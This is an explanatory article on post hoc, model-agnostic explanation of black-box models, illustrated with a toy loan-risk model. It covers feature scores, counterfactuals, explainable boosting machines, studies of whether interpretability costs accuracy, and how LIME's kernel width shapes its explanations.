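# Explaining black-box models after training: accuracy, transparency and what readers must know about the explainer

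## What a model-agnostic explanation is

A model-agnostic explanation describes how a predictive model behaves using only the model's inputs and outputs. Producing one requires no access to the model's code or internal numbers, so the same method can explain a neural network, a thousand decision trees that vote together, or a commercial scoring system whose owner keeps the formula secret. Such methods belong to explainable artificial intelligence, a field in which interest became widespread only from 2017, according to Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, date the wish for transparent algorithms to at least the 1990s, or to the 1970s if one counts expert systems, early programs that reasoned from stored rules.

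Training a machine learning model means fitting a function to past cases, such as old loans whose outcomes the lender knows. The function then takes the features of a new case (its input variables, such as income or number of accounts) and returns a prediction. If x is the list of feature values and f is the trained model, the prediction is f(x).

People call f a black box when they cannot follow how it gets from x to f(x). Sokol and Flach, drawing on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, say this happens either because the owner withholds the workings or because they are too complex for any human to understand. They add that opacity comes in degrees and depends on the observer. Someone who knows how to read a decision tree can follow a small one but gets lost in a large enough one.

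An explainer is a separate procedure that someone runs on f after training. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that such tools often don't need to know how the algorithm works inside, provided they can query it for outputs on chosen inputs. For example, the explainer can submit an applicant's file with one entry altered, or a photograph with one corner blacked out, even if no such case ever occurred. It then condenses the outputs into something a person can read.

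### A loan model with four outputs

A made-up lending model shows the pieces at work. It has two features: L equals 1 if the applicant has a record of late payments and 0 otherwise, and D equals 1 if the applicant carries high debt and 0 otherwise. The prediction is the risk of default in per cent:

f(L, D) = 10 + 20L + 10D + 30LD

| Applicant | L | D | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 0 | 10% |
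| Late payments only | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| High debt only | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 70% |

The features are realistic enough. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models on features such as debt ratio and number of late payments. A real black box, however, would hide its formula. The explainer gets only the right-hand column of the table, but readers can also see the formula, so they can easily check whether an explanation is true of the model.

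The applicant who wants an explanation has both problems and scores 70. The last term, 30LD, complicates this case because it is zero unless both features equal 1. Late payments therefore add 20 points to the predicted risk of someone with low debt and 50 points to that of someone with high debt. High debt adds 10 points without late payments and 40 with them. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. An additive model gives each feature one fixed contribution, so it cannot reproduce the interaction. If fitted exactly to the first three rows of the table, it would predict 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 for this applicant, 30 points too low.

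Four queries are enough to recover the interaction here, since 70 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 30. But a model with twenty yes-or-no features has more than a million possible inputs, so practical explainers query only a sample and summarise the results. The summary can be wrong about the model.

### Post hoc, model-agnostic, local

Researchers classify explanation methods by when the explanation is produced, what the explainer needs from the model, and how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers.

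A short decision tree or a small regression needs no explainer because, as Phillips and colleagues put it, the model itself is the explanation. Post hoc methods explain other models after training, without changing them. Lipton distinguishes the two by the questions they address. Readers can see how a transparent model works, while a post hoc explanation gives them other information about a model and often leaves its mechanism unclear. He still sees value in post hoc explanations. People often explain their own decisions, and listeners find these explanations useful even though nobody supposes that they describe what the brain did.

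A post hoc method can be model-specific, though writers often treat "post hoc" and "model-agnostic" as synonyms. Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of an image that contributed to a classification, is post hoc because it works on finished models, but model-specific because it needs the internal signals of one family of neural networks. *Transparent AI* (2025) describes model-specific methods as generally more precise and model-agnostic ones as more widely applicable, which is roughly what one would expect, since model-agnostic methods don't use the model's internals. Which kind is more common depends on the field. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) attributes the dominance of post hoc techniques to their being model-agnostic, but most methods for analysing tissue images are model-specific, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)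 in Computational Pathology* (2026).

A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as our applicant's 70. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The two can differ sharply when features interact. Suppose half of a lender's applicants carry high debt, and the share is the same among those who pay late and those who don't. Late payments then raise the predicted risk by 35 points on average, because the effect is 20 points in one debt group and 50 in the other. The average is a correct global summary, but no individual applicant's risk rises by that amount.

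### Why an explainer costs no accuracy

A model's accuracy depends only on how its predictions compare with what happened, such as whether people with high scores defaulted more often than people with low ones. An explainer uses the predictions but never changes them. The loan model returns 10, 30, 20 and 70 both before and after it is explained, so every measure of its accuracy stays the same. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, therefore list post hoc methods as having no effect on predictive accuracy, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing networks, calls this guaranteed.

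The contrast is with interpretable models, where the designer restricts the form of the model before training and may lose accuracy by it. (How often that loss occurs in practice is a matter of dispute.)

However, even an explainer that returned random scores would meet this guarantee, so meeting it is no evidence that an explanation is good. The guarantee also covers only the model being explained. If a data scientist learns from an explanation that the model relies on a worthless feature, removes the feature and retrains, the new model can have a different accuracy. The guarantee doesn't cover decisions people make with the model either, and a loan officer who reads an explanation may decide better or worse than before.

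### The 2016 case for separating model and explainer

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made the best-known argument for separating the explanation from the model. At the time, they wrote, the usual way to meet the demand for explanations was to use interpretable models. They thought this gave up too much, starting with accuracy.

A program that judges whether a sentence is favourable, for example, must handle a vocabulary too large for a short list of rules or a small decision tree. It must also handle words that modify one another, as when "not" reverses what follows. A model that does both will be too complicated for people to understand as a whole. If a separate procedure produces the explanation, the designer can choose the most accurate model available and deal with readability afterwards.

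Separating the explainer from the model also allows a choice of explanation. An interpretable model comes with one kind built in, such as the paths of a decision tree or the weights of a linear model. But one reader may want the evidence for a prediction, another (someone debugging the model, say) the evidence against it, and a third what the model would have predicted had the facts been different. Readers also differ in how much detail they will tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050. With a separate explainer, a lender could give the applicant one sentence and the auditor a long table, both about the same model.

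The explanation can use different terms from the model's own inputs. For example, many language models turn each word into a list of numbers that mean nothing to a person, but an explainer can report its results in terms of the words. A company that replaces its model can also keep the explanation format its staff have learned to read, and compare the old and new models on the same kind of chart.

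For example, Ribeiro and colleagues explain how two very different classifiers, a simple regression on single words and a neural network, judge the sentence "This is not bad." Both explanations are bar charts with a weight for each word. For the network, "not" and "bad" both get positive weights because only the two together produce the favourable verdict, the same kind of interaction as in the loan model. The chart is easy to read, but a reader could conclude that "bad" on its own counts in a sentence's favour, and nothing in the chart rules that out.

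The paper is a position paper that openly acknowledges limits. A complex model may still be impossible to summarize globally. Local explanations may appear to contradict each other because a flexible model can use the same feature differently from case to case. In the loan model, for example, late payments count for 20 points in one file and 50 in the next. Where law or ethics requires an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable however well one explains it. Ribeiro and colleagues also grant that interpretable models sometimes match black boxes when given a few carefully prepared features. They say one can trade detail against faithfulness in a controlled way if one can measure how faithful the explanation is. They mention this condition only in passing, but their argument depends on it most.

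### What the reader reads

Explanations of the same model can look quite different, and it helps to classify them by what the reader takes the information from.

A feature-based explanation gives each feature a score for its part in the prediction. SHAP, for example, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, assigns every feature an importance value for one particular prediction. The crudest way to score the loan applicant's features is to remove each in turn and note how far the prediction falls. Without late payments it falls from 70 to 20, a score of 50. Without high debt it falls from 70 to 30, a score of 40. These scores add up to 90, although the applicant is only 60 points above someone with neither problem. The sum is 30 points too high because each removal also removes the 30-point interaction between the two features, so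 the interaction is counted twice. Methods that give one score per feature must all handle those 30 points somehow, and they differ in how they do it.

In a visual explanation, as the term is used here, the information lies in a shape or position in the picture. A bar chart of the scores doesn't qualify, because the reader still reads two numbers, now from the lengths of the bars. A plot of predicted risk against late payments, with one line for each level of debt, does qualify. The low-debt line climbs from 10 to 30 and the high-debt line from 20 to 70. Because the lines are not parallel, the reader can see at a glance that late payments and debt interact, which two bars would have hidden. A heat map laid over a photograph is also visual, since it shows the reader *where* in the image the evidence lies.

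Visualisations and feature scores differ in how people read them, but the same computation may produce both. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues observe that almost all model-agnostic visualisation methods work together with feature scores, because it is hard to visualise a model's behaviour from its inputs and outputs alone.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the model's decision. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent. One counterfactual for our applicant is that without the late payments, the predicted risk would have been 20 per cent and the lender would have approved the loan. Lower debt would also have led to approval, with a predicted risk of 30 per cent. Phillips and colleagues point out that a case often has several widely differing counterfactuals, and that the reader usually gets only one.

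Counterfactuals describe only the model, even though they sound like advice. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which gives them a better score without making them more able to repay.

### Accuracy, fidelity and what the reader knows

Explaining a black box therefore involves both the model's accuracy, which is how well its predictions match the world, and the explanation's fidelity, which is how closely it matches the model. The two are easy to confuse, but either can be high when the other is low. Murdoch and colleagues call them predictive and descriptive accuracy and say they often conflict, because the complicated models that predict well in settings such as image analysis are also harder to describe correctly. They also require relevancy, which means the explanation must give a particular audience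 some insight into its problem.

Relevancy depends on the reader's knowledge. Sokol and Flach define explainability as reasoning applied to transparent information about a model using the reader's background knowledge, so the same output may explain a prediction to one person but not to another. Interpretable models also require background knowledge. To read a linear model's coefficients properly, a reader has to know whether the features share a scale and how they correlate. Sokol and Flach also cite a study in which people without technical training looked at a drawing of a decision tree and wrongly assumed that the top feature was the most important.

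Explanations with higher fidelity tend to be harder to read. The loan model's complete formula has perfect fidelity, but it is useless to an applicant who does not know what the product LD does. The two scores, 50 and 40, are far easier to read, but to use them correctly the reader must know that each is the drop from removing one feature from this applicant's file, and that they cannot be added together.

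The reader also has to know which cases an explanation covers. In *Nothing Else Matters*, which proposes if-then rules as explanations, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) object that their own earlier method, local linear explanations, may be right about the case in hand but gives no sign of which other cases the explanation covers. A loan officer who learns that late payments were worth 50 points for our applicant, and applies that figure to the next applicant, who has low debt, will overstate the effect by 30 points. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe a similar failure when engineers hand their results to decision-makers. The engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent. The decision-makers want to know what would happen if they intervened,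 and they read the list as though it showed this.

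## Deciding whether a black box is worth keeping

A lender needs an explainer only if it decides to use a black box. Simpler models sometimes predict as well as complex ones, or better, but many people choose a black box by default because they believe complex models always predict better. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points to several counterexamples and advises analysts to compare the performance of models of different complexity on the problem at hand.

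### Measuring the gap

The lender divides its past loans into three parts. It fits every candidate model on the training part and uses the validation part to choose each model's settings, such as how deep a tree may grow. Then it counts errors on the test part, which played no role in the earlier steps. Every candidate gets the same three parts, since otherwise one model could look better only because its test loans were easier. Repeating the process with a new division shows how much the result depends on the split. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, for example, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) put half of each dataset into training and a quarter each into validation and testing, and did this four times.

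Suppose the test set contains 2,000 loans. The best black box misclassifies 260 of them and the best interpretable model 276, so their accuracies are 87.0 and 86.2 per cent. With this gap of 0.8 percentage points, the interpretable model would make 80 more errors per 10,000 applications.

The gap could be due to chance, though. Both models judged the same loans, so the comparison depends only on loans that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the interpretable model alone misjudged 68 loans and the black box alone misjudged 52. The difference is 16, and its standard error is roughly the square root of 68 + 52, or about 11. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 5 fewer errors by the interpretable model to about 37 more, or from 27 fewer to 187 more per 10,000 applications, so this test can't establish that the black box is better. With 20,000 test loans and the same error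 rates, the interval would narrow to between 46 and 114 extra errors per 10,000, and the lender could be fairly confident that the black box was better.

The cost of 80 errors depends on their type. If a missed default costs the lender $5,000 and turning away a good customer costs $500, then 20 missed defaults and 60 wrong refusals cost $130,000. If there are 60 missed defaults and 20 wrong refusals instead, the total is $310,000.

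The choice also affects more people than the net figure suggests. At the rates above, choosing the black box over the interpretable model would prevent 340 applicants in every 10,000 from being misjudged, but would misjudge 260 others whom the interpretable model would have judged correctly. The lender has to weigh this against the advantages of a model it can read, such as being able to spot a nonsensical rule before it affects anyone.

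### How the strongest interpretable models work

A comparison is only as good as the interpretable model in it. One strong candidate is the generalised additive model, or GAM, which predicts with a sum of curves:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

Each g is a curve fitted to one feature during training, where a linear model would allow only a straight line. Income can therefore raise the risk at one point of its range and lower it at another. Because the curves add up, a reader can plot each one and see everything the model does with that feature. The drawback is that a plain GAM has no interactions. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, note that complex interactions are hard to estimate with the usual smooth curves, so analysts often leave them out.

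The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves by boosting, which means adding up many small corrections. Suppose the four risks in the loan model's table are the true default rates and the four kinds of applicant are equally common. The EBM starts from the average rate, 32.5 per cent. Applicants with late payments default 17.5 points more often than average and those without them 17.5 points less often, so the EBM moves its late-payments curve a small step in those directions. It then does the same for debt, where the differences are 12.5 points either way, and goes back to late payments. After many rounds, the curves settle at plus or minus 17.5 points for late payments and plus or minus 12.5 for debt.

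These curves can't reproduce the interaction. What remains is an error of 7.5 points for every applicant, too low for those with neither problem or both, and too high for those with one. EBMs can therefore add a few terms for pairs of features, which a reader can view as small grids. Here one pair term removes the whole error:

| Applicant | True default rate | Two curves | Two curves and a pair term |
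|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Late payments only | 30% | 37.5% | 30% |
| High debt only | 20% | 27.5% | 20% |
| Both | 70% | 62.5% | 70% |

(For yes-or-no outcomes a real EBM does its adding on a logarithmic scale of odds and converts the total to a probability at the end. The example skips that step.)

For the applicant with both problems, the model predicts 32.5 + 17.5 + 12.5 + 7.5 = 70. The model computes its prediction by adding these same numbers, which is why Greenwell, in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, calls an EBM's explanations of its output exact.

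The table also shows why the gap depends on what the model is for. A lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent makes the same decisions with all three columns, so it gains nothing from the interaction, but one that sets interest rates by predicted risk would misprice every loan without it.

A GAM's curves for single features and grids for pairs cannot capture an effect that depends on five features at once, so *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) predicts that GAMs will perform worse on datasets where such high-order interactions dominate.

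Small decision trees handle interactions naturally. A tree for our lender could approve everyone without late payments, then check the debt of the rest and refuse those with high debt. That tree has two checks and three endpoints, or leaves. The usual algorithm for growing a tree is greedy. It picks the best first split, then the best split within each branch, and never revisits earlier splits. A first split that looks good on its own can therefore lead to a poor or needlessly large tree.

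Optimised sparse trees avoid this by searching over whole trees for the one with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of leaves

where λ is a penalty the analyst chooses. With λ at 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least one case in a hundred to be worth adding. The number of possible trees is enormous, so the algorithm calculates the best score that any tree in a large family could reach and discards the family if that isn't good enough. According to Billa and colleagues, one such method, GOSDT, produces much smaller trees than greedy training does, with slightly lower accuracy, but takes about a hundred times as long.

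### Whether transparency has to cost accuracy

The belief in a trade-off has a mathematical basis. A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, including every smooth additive model, while an additive model can't reproduce most of what a network can. With unlimited data and perfect training, the network should therefore never do worse. Against this background, Ribeiro and colleagues claim that restricting machine learning to interpretable models is "often a severe limitation".

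Real lenders have limited data, and a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the training sample more easily than a simpler one can. The size of the accuracy gap between the two therefore has to be measured.

Rudin's position is that on many problems there is no gap worth speaking of. She made the argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. It concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table whose columns are age, income and number of late payments. On such data, she argues, complex and simple models often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the features carefully. Being able to read the model helps with that preparation, because an analyst who sees a strange curve can go back and fix the data. A fair comparison would then allow for several rounds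 of improvement, whereas most benchmarks train each model once on a fixed table. (Rudin also objects that explanations of black boxes can misrepresent them, which is a separate argument.)

She also argues from the number of good models. On many datasets, many models have an error within, say, half a percentage point of the best, because the outcome is partly random and different ways of predicting it fit the data about equally well. When there are many such models, at least one may well be simple enough to read. The loan example is a small case of this. The additive model and the full formula give different risks for every applicant, but the same decisions at a cut-off of 50 per cent.

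By this argument, a simple, accurate model is likely to exist for many problems, but it is not guaranteed. The set of good models may be large and contain only complicated ones. Even if a simple one exists, someone has to find it, which is partly why optimised trees take so much computation to build. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021), Rudin and colleagues themselves say it may seem "absolutely magical" that simple yet accurate models exist for so many real datasets.

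The existence of many good models also makes it harder to draw conclusions about the world from an interpretable one. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares algorithms for fitting additive models and finds that they can lead to different insights about the same data. An EBM's curve for age shows exactly how that EBM uses age, but another additive model could predict just as well with a different curve.

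### What the comparisons have found

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods* cites an early finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known collection of datasets. The remaining difference can still justify using a complex model. For example, if approving everyone would be wrong in 2,000 cases out of 10,000 and a complex model is wrong in 1,000, a simple model that achieves 90 per cent of this improvement is wrong in 1,100, or 100 more than the complex model.

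Modern additive models do better than the simple models of that period. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They tuned all the models extensively, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This refutes the idea that only a black box can be highly accurate. But there may still be a gap on a particular dataset, so a lender has to measure it on its own data.

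Kruschel and colleagues also examined how readable the models' output was, but these results are more open to dispute. Billa and colleagues report that no other GAM variant beat EBMs or IGANN, a GAM built from small neural networks, on performance and interpretability together. But they find some of the interpretability ratings counter-intuitive, since decision trees scored low.

Doohan and colleagues covered far more datasets by reviewing peer-reviewed papers that had tested both GAMs and neural networks on the same real data. They found 143 such papers, with 430 datasets. Neither method was consistently better on the most common measures of performance. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more features, as the theory suggests, although this advantage shrank over the years. GAMs remained competitive on smaller datasets.

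This result needs caution for two reasons. First, when a paper reported several versions of a model, the reviewers used the best-performing one, which favours whichever type of model the original researchers had tried harder to improve. Second, neural networks are often not the best-performing black box, so matching them does not prove that a model matches the best one available. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, gradient-boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, generally outperform deep neural networks on tabular data.

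Billa and colleagues ran the largest study of interpretable models, testing sixteen methods on 216 real datasets. Nine methods predicted quantities (regression) on 137 datasets, and seven predicted one of two categories (classification) on the other 79. Four algorithms, including EBMs, appear in both groups, so the study covers twelve different algorithms. The researchers limited ordinary decision trees to six levels to keep them readable, and trained models more than 700,000 times in all.

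In regression, EBMs ranked first, followed by IGANN, by a linear model with added powers and products of features, and by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. On the loan data, such a search could find 10 + 20L + 10D + 30LD. Plain linear models did worst. Properties of the dataset, such as how far it departed from a straight-line relationship, largely predicted the order.

The ranking was much less clear for classification. EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probability method, did poorly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank. The researchers also could not predict from a dataset's properties which method would perform best. Predicting whether a borrower will default is a classification problem, so our lender should train several interpretable models before concluding that none is good enough.

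Billa and colleagues also tested the models on data unlike their training data. In regression, for example, they removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from training and tested on that quarter. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN still performed best, while decision trees and the linear model with added products did worse relative to the others. This matters to a lender because the next recession may look unlike anything in its records.

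However, the study contains no black boxes, so it can't measure the gap. It shows which interpretable models belong in the comparison and how easily one can handicap them. IGANN's creators had earlier found that it could beat EBMs, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues found EBMs stronger, and attribute the difference to the earlier study having allowed no interactions in its EBMs. Comparing a carefully tuned black box with an EBM without interactions would likewise overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a transparent model.

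### Foundation models and new interpretable designs

Black boxes have improved since those comparisons. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a great many tables, often artificial ones. Given a lender's past loans and a new application, it predicts the outcome without being retrained. The analyst firm AIMultiple reports that on medium-sized datasets with both numbers and categories, the foundation model LimiX-2 had an average area under the ROC curve of 85.5 per cent, against 83.4 for CatBoost, the best of the older methods. This area is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one, so a two-point gain does not translate directly into 200 fewer errors per 10,000 predictions.

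In AIMultiple's ranking, the performance of logistic regression, a simple linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, varied widely with the data. It reached 91.2 per cent on a group of purely numeric datasets, where LimiX-2 reached 93.7, but only 77.5 on mixed ones. AIMultiple is an analyst firm, and its ranking is weaker evidence than a peer-reviewed study. Some of its dataset groups are also tiny, and the one for large numeric tables contains a single two-category dataset.

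Designers of interpretable models have responded by borrowing from black boxes. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents TICL³, a method that uses a foundation model to help fit linear models. TICL³ first fits a single linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, it then finds the training cases that the foundation model represents most similarly and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on them. The prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs. Across 386 evaluations on classification datasets, TICL³ came within 1.1 percentage points of the foundation model TabICLv2 and beat CatBoost 266 times.

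The remaining gap is small, but the model is still partly a black box. For our applicant with both problems, TICL³ would give weights for late payments and debt that add up exactly to the score the model uses. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the weights do not show how the features influenced the choice of similar cases, or why the fitting produced those weights. The next applicant gets different weights, so there is no single formula to inspect in advance.

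*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) starts from a neural network instead. A second network splits its internal signals into many separate ones, and an algorithm looks for a rule that describes the cases in which each signal is strong, such as people under 21 who work few hours. The prediction is a weighted sum of these signals. The table gives results on three of the paper's seven datasets, as F1 scores averaged over the categories, where 1 is perfect and a rare category counts as much as a common one. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees.

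| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, 1,000 cases | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Spam email, 4,601 cases | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| Forest cover, 581,012 cases | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |

On the credit data, logistic regression does as well as XNNTab and nearly as well as XGBoost, so a lender with similar data would gain little from either. On the forest data, logistic regression does far worse than XGBoost, and XNNTab closes much of the gap but not all of it. Elhadri and colleagues did not test an explainable boosting machine (EBM), so we can't tell from their results whether XNNTab beats the strongest older interpretable model.

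XNNTab's readability is also debatable. A prediction involves an average of 115 active signals on the forest data and 19 on the credit data. The rules do not always fit. In a dataset on income, one rule covered only 24 per cent of the cases it was supposed to describe. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that finding the rules is itself a post hoc step that sometimes fails.

### Images and text

Everything so far has concerned tables, where a column means the same thing in every row. In photographs, the pixel in row 40 and column 60 may show a dog's ear in one picture and grass in the next. An additive model could fit a readable curve for that pixel's brightness, but the curve would be almost useless for recognizing dogs. That depends on how large numbers of pixels combine, which additive models leave out. Raw text has the same problem, since "not" changes the meaning of words that follow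 it.

The studies by Kruschel, Billa and Doohan therefore do not support replacing an image classifier with an EBM. Rudin does include computer vision among the areas where interpretable models could replace black boxes, but this requires models designed for images.

Sometimes people can turn raw material into a table before training a model. The spam dataset above is an example, with columns for how often certain words and characters occur in an email and how long its runs of capital letters are. On this table, logistic regression comes within 0.036 of XGBoost. However, someone had to decide which words to count, and no model trained on the table can use any evidence they left out.

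### Whether people find interpretable models easier

Both sides of the dispute usually assume that a small tree or a linear model is easier for people to understand than a black box with an explainer. If that is wrong, a lender could give up accuracy for a simpler model that people find no easier to understand.

Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021), in *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, studied how end users perceive different kinds of model. Textbook diagrams often show explainability falling steadily as performance rises. Users perceived a much less gradual trade-off that varied with the situation, so the researchers advise against applying a ranking from one application to another.

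People can feel that they understand a model and still be wrong about it. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), a study of two public policy problems, Andrew Bell and colleagues therefore asked participants to predict a model's output and identify its most important feature, as well as to say how well they felt they understood it. They found that black boxes may be as explainable as interpretable models. They suggest that interpretable models have their own weaknesses as explanations, and that extra information about a model can confuse people and make them perform worse.

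The finding concerns particular models, explanations and tasks. An interpretable model such as an EBM still has the advantage that an auditor with enough time can check its curves exactly against its predictions, whether or not loan officers find the curves easy to understand. But a lender that accepts 80 extra errors per 10,000 so that its loan officers can understand the model should test whether they understand it.

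## Explaining one prediction with a local linear model

A lender that keeps its black box can still describe it with a simple model, if that description only has to be accurate for one applicant and others like them. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does this with a linear model. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, still count it among the most prominent model-agnostic explainers, but list fidelity, stability and fit to particular domains as its weak points.

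### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME starts by describing the case in yes-or-no features that a person can read. In a text, each word gets a 1 if it is present and a 0 if LIME has removed it. In a photograph, the features are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and a 0 means LIME has greyed the patch out. In a table, a 1 usually means the value lies in the same range as in the original case. The original case is therefore a row of ones, whatever the black box takes as input.

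LIME then makes randomly altered copies of the case, 5,000 by default for tables. It turns each copy back into something the black box accepts, such as a sentence with words missing, and records the prediction. Copies closer to the original get more weight, so a sentence missing one word counts more than one missing ten. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the black box's predictions for the weighted copies. This linear model is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation.

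Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that labelled newsgroup messages as Christian or atheist and got 94 per cent of its test messages right. LIME's explanation for one message listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheist group. The same classifier was right only 57.3 per cent of the time on pages from religious and atheist websites.

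### The objective

Formally, LIME chooses the surrogate g from a set G of simple models so as to minimise

Loss(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box and x is the case. The loss is the surrogate's local error:

Loss(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies. Each copy appears twice, as z in the black box's own terms and as z′ in ones and zeros. The bracket is the gap between the two models' predictions for that copy, and πₓ(z) is the copy's weight:

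πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the case, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The weight is 0.37 for a copy at distance σ and 0.02 for one at distance 2σ.

Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and to infinity if it uses more, so it works as a hard limit. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the surrogate on those features alone.

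Minimising this objective gives the best linear model with K features, but that model may still describe the black box badly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the case, no linear explanation may be faithful. They suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits the black box on the altered copies and showing the user this estimate. A common measure is the local R², the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), for example, averages it over all test cases.

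In the original tests of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable classifiers that used at most ten features for any one prediction. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of these features on average, but this doesn't show that its coefficients were the right size.

### The loan applicant

The loan model has only four possible inputs, so LIME can query all of them and needs no random sampling. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is

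g(L, D) = 2.5 + 35L + 25D

Each coefficient is the feature's average effect across the two levels of the other feature. For our applicant, the surrogate predicts 2.5 + 35 + 25 = 62.5 per cent, while the black box predicts 70. The surrogate is 7.5 points off for every applicant because it has no term for the interaction. The EBM without its pair term gave the same four predictions for the same reason.

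Removing this applicant's late payments would lower the model's prediction by 50 points. A reader who takes the 35 as this effect will underestimate it by 15 points, even though the fit's R² is 0.89.

Equal weights don't account for how close each file is to the applicant's own. Suppose instead that the applicant's own file has weight 1, a file with one feature changed has weight w, and a file with both changed has weight w². LIME's formula gives weights of this form when the squared distance is the number of changes.

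| Weight w of a file with one change | Late payments | High debt | Intercept | Surrogate's prediction for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | 25.0 | 2.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.0 | 30.0 | −3.3 | 66.7% |
| 0.1 | 47.3 | 37.3 | −14.8 | 69.8% |

As w shrinks, the coefficients approach 50 and 40, the drops in predicted risk when each feature is removed from this applicant's file. The surrogate becomes more accurate for the applicant but less accurate for people further away. In the last row, it gives someone with neither problem a risk of minus 14.8 per cent, where the black box gives 10. LIME can therefore report anything between 35 and 50 points for late payments, depending on the kernel width, and each figure is the correct solution to the objective for that width.

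### How far the neighbourhood reaches

The problem is easier to see in a model with a single feature. Suppose the model is f(x) = |x|, which falls until x reaches 0 and then rises, and we want to explain its prediction at x = 1. If we fit a line to the points 0, 1 and 2, where the predictions are 0, 1 and 2, its slope is 1. If we instead use all whole numbers from −2 to 4, equally weighted, the predictions are 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the slope is 12/28, or about 0.43.

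Both slopes are computed correctly. A slope of 1 is right for small changes around x = 1, while 0.43 is the average trend over a range that includes part of the falling side. The wider fit has some warning signs: its R² is only 0.47, and it predicts 1.86 at x = 1, where the model outputs 1. But a reader who sees only the coefficient can't tell which range produced it.

Making the neighbourhood very small doesn't solve the problem. If only the applicant's own file has significant weight, a constant prediction of 70 fits perfectly, leaving no variation for the coefficients to explain. The standard program also slightly penalises large coefficients, which shrinks them towards zero when the weights are tiny.

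Between these extremes, the choice of width can distort the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a slightly simplified LIME on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignored eight other features. The two active features are equally strong, but at a width of 1 LIME gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ vanished, so a reader of that explanation would conclude that the model did not use x₂.

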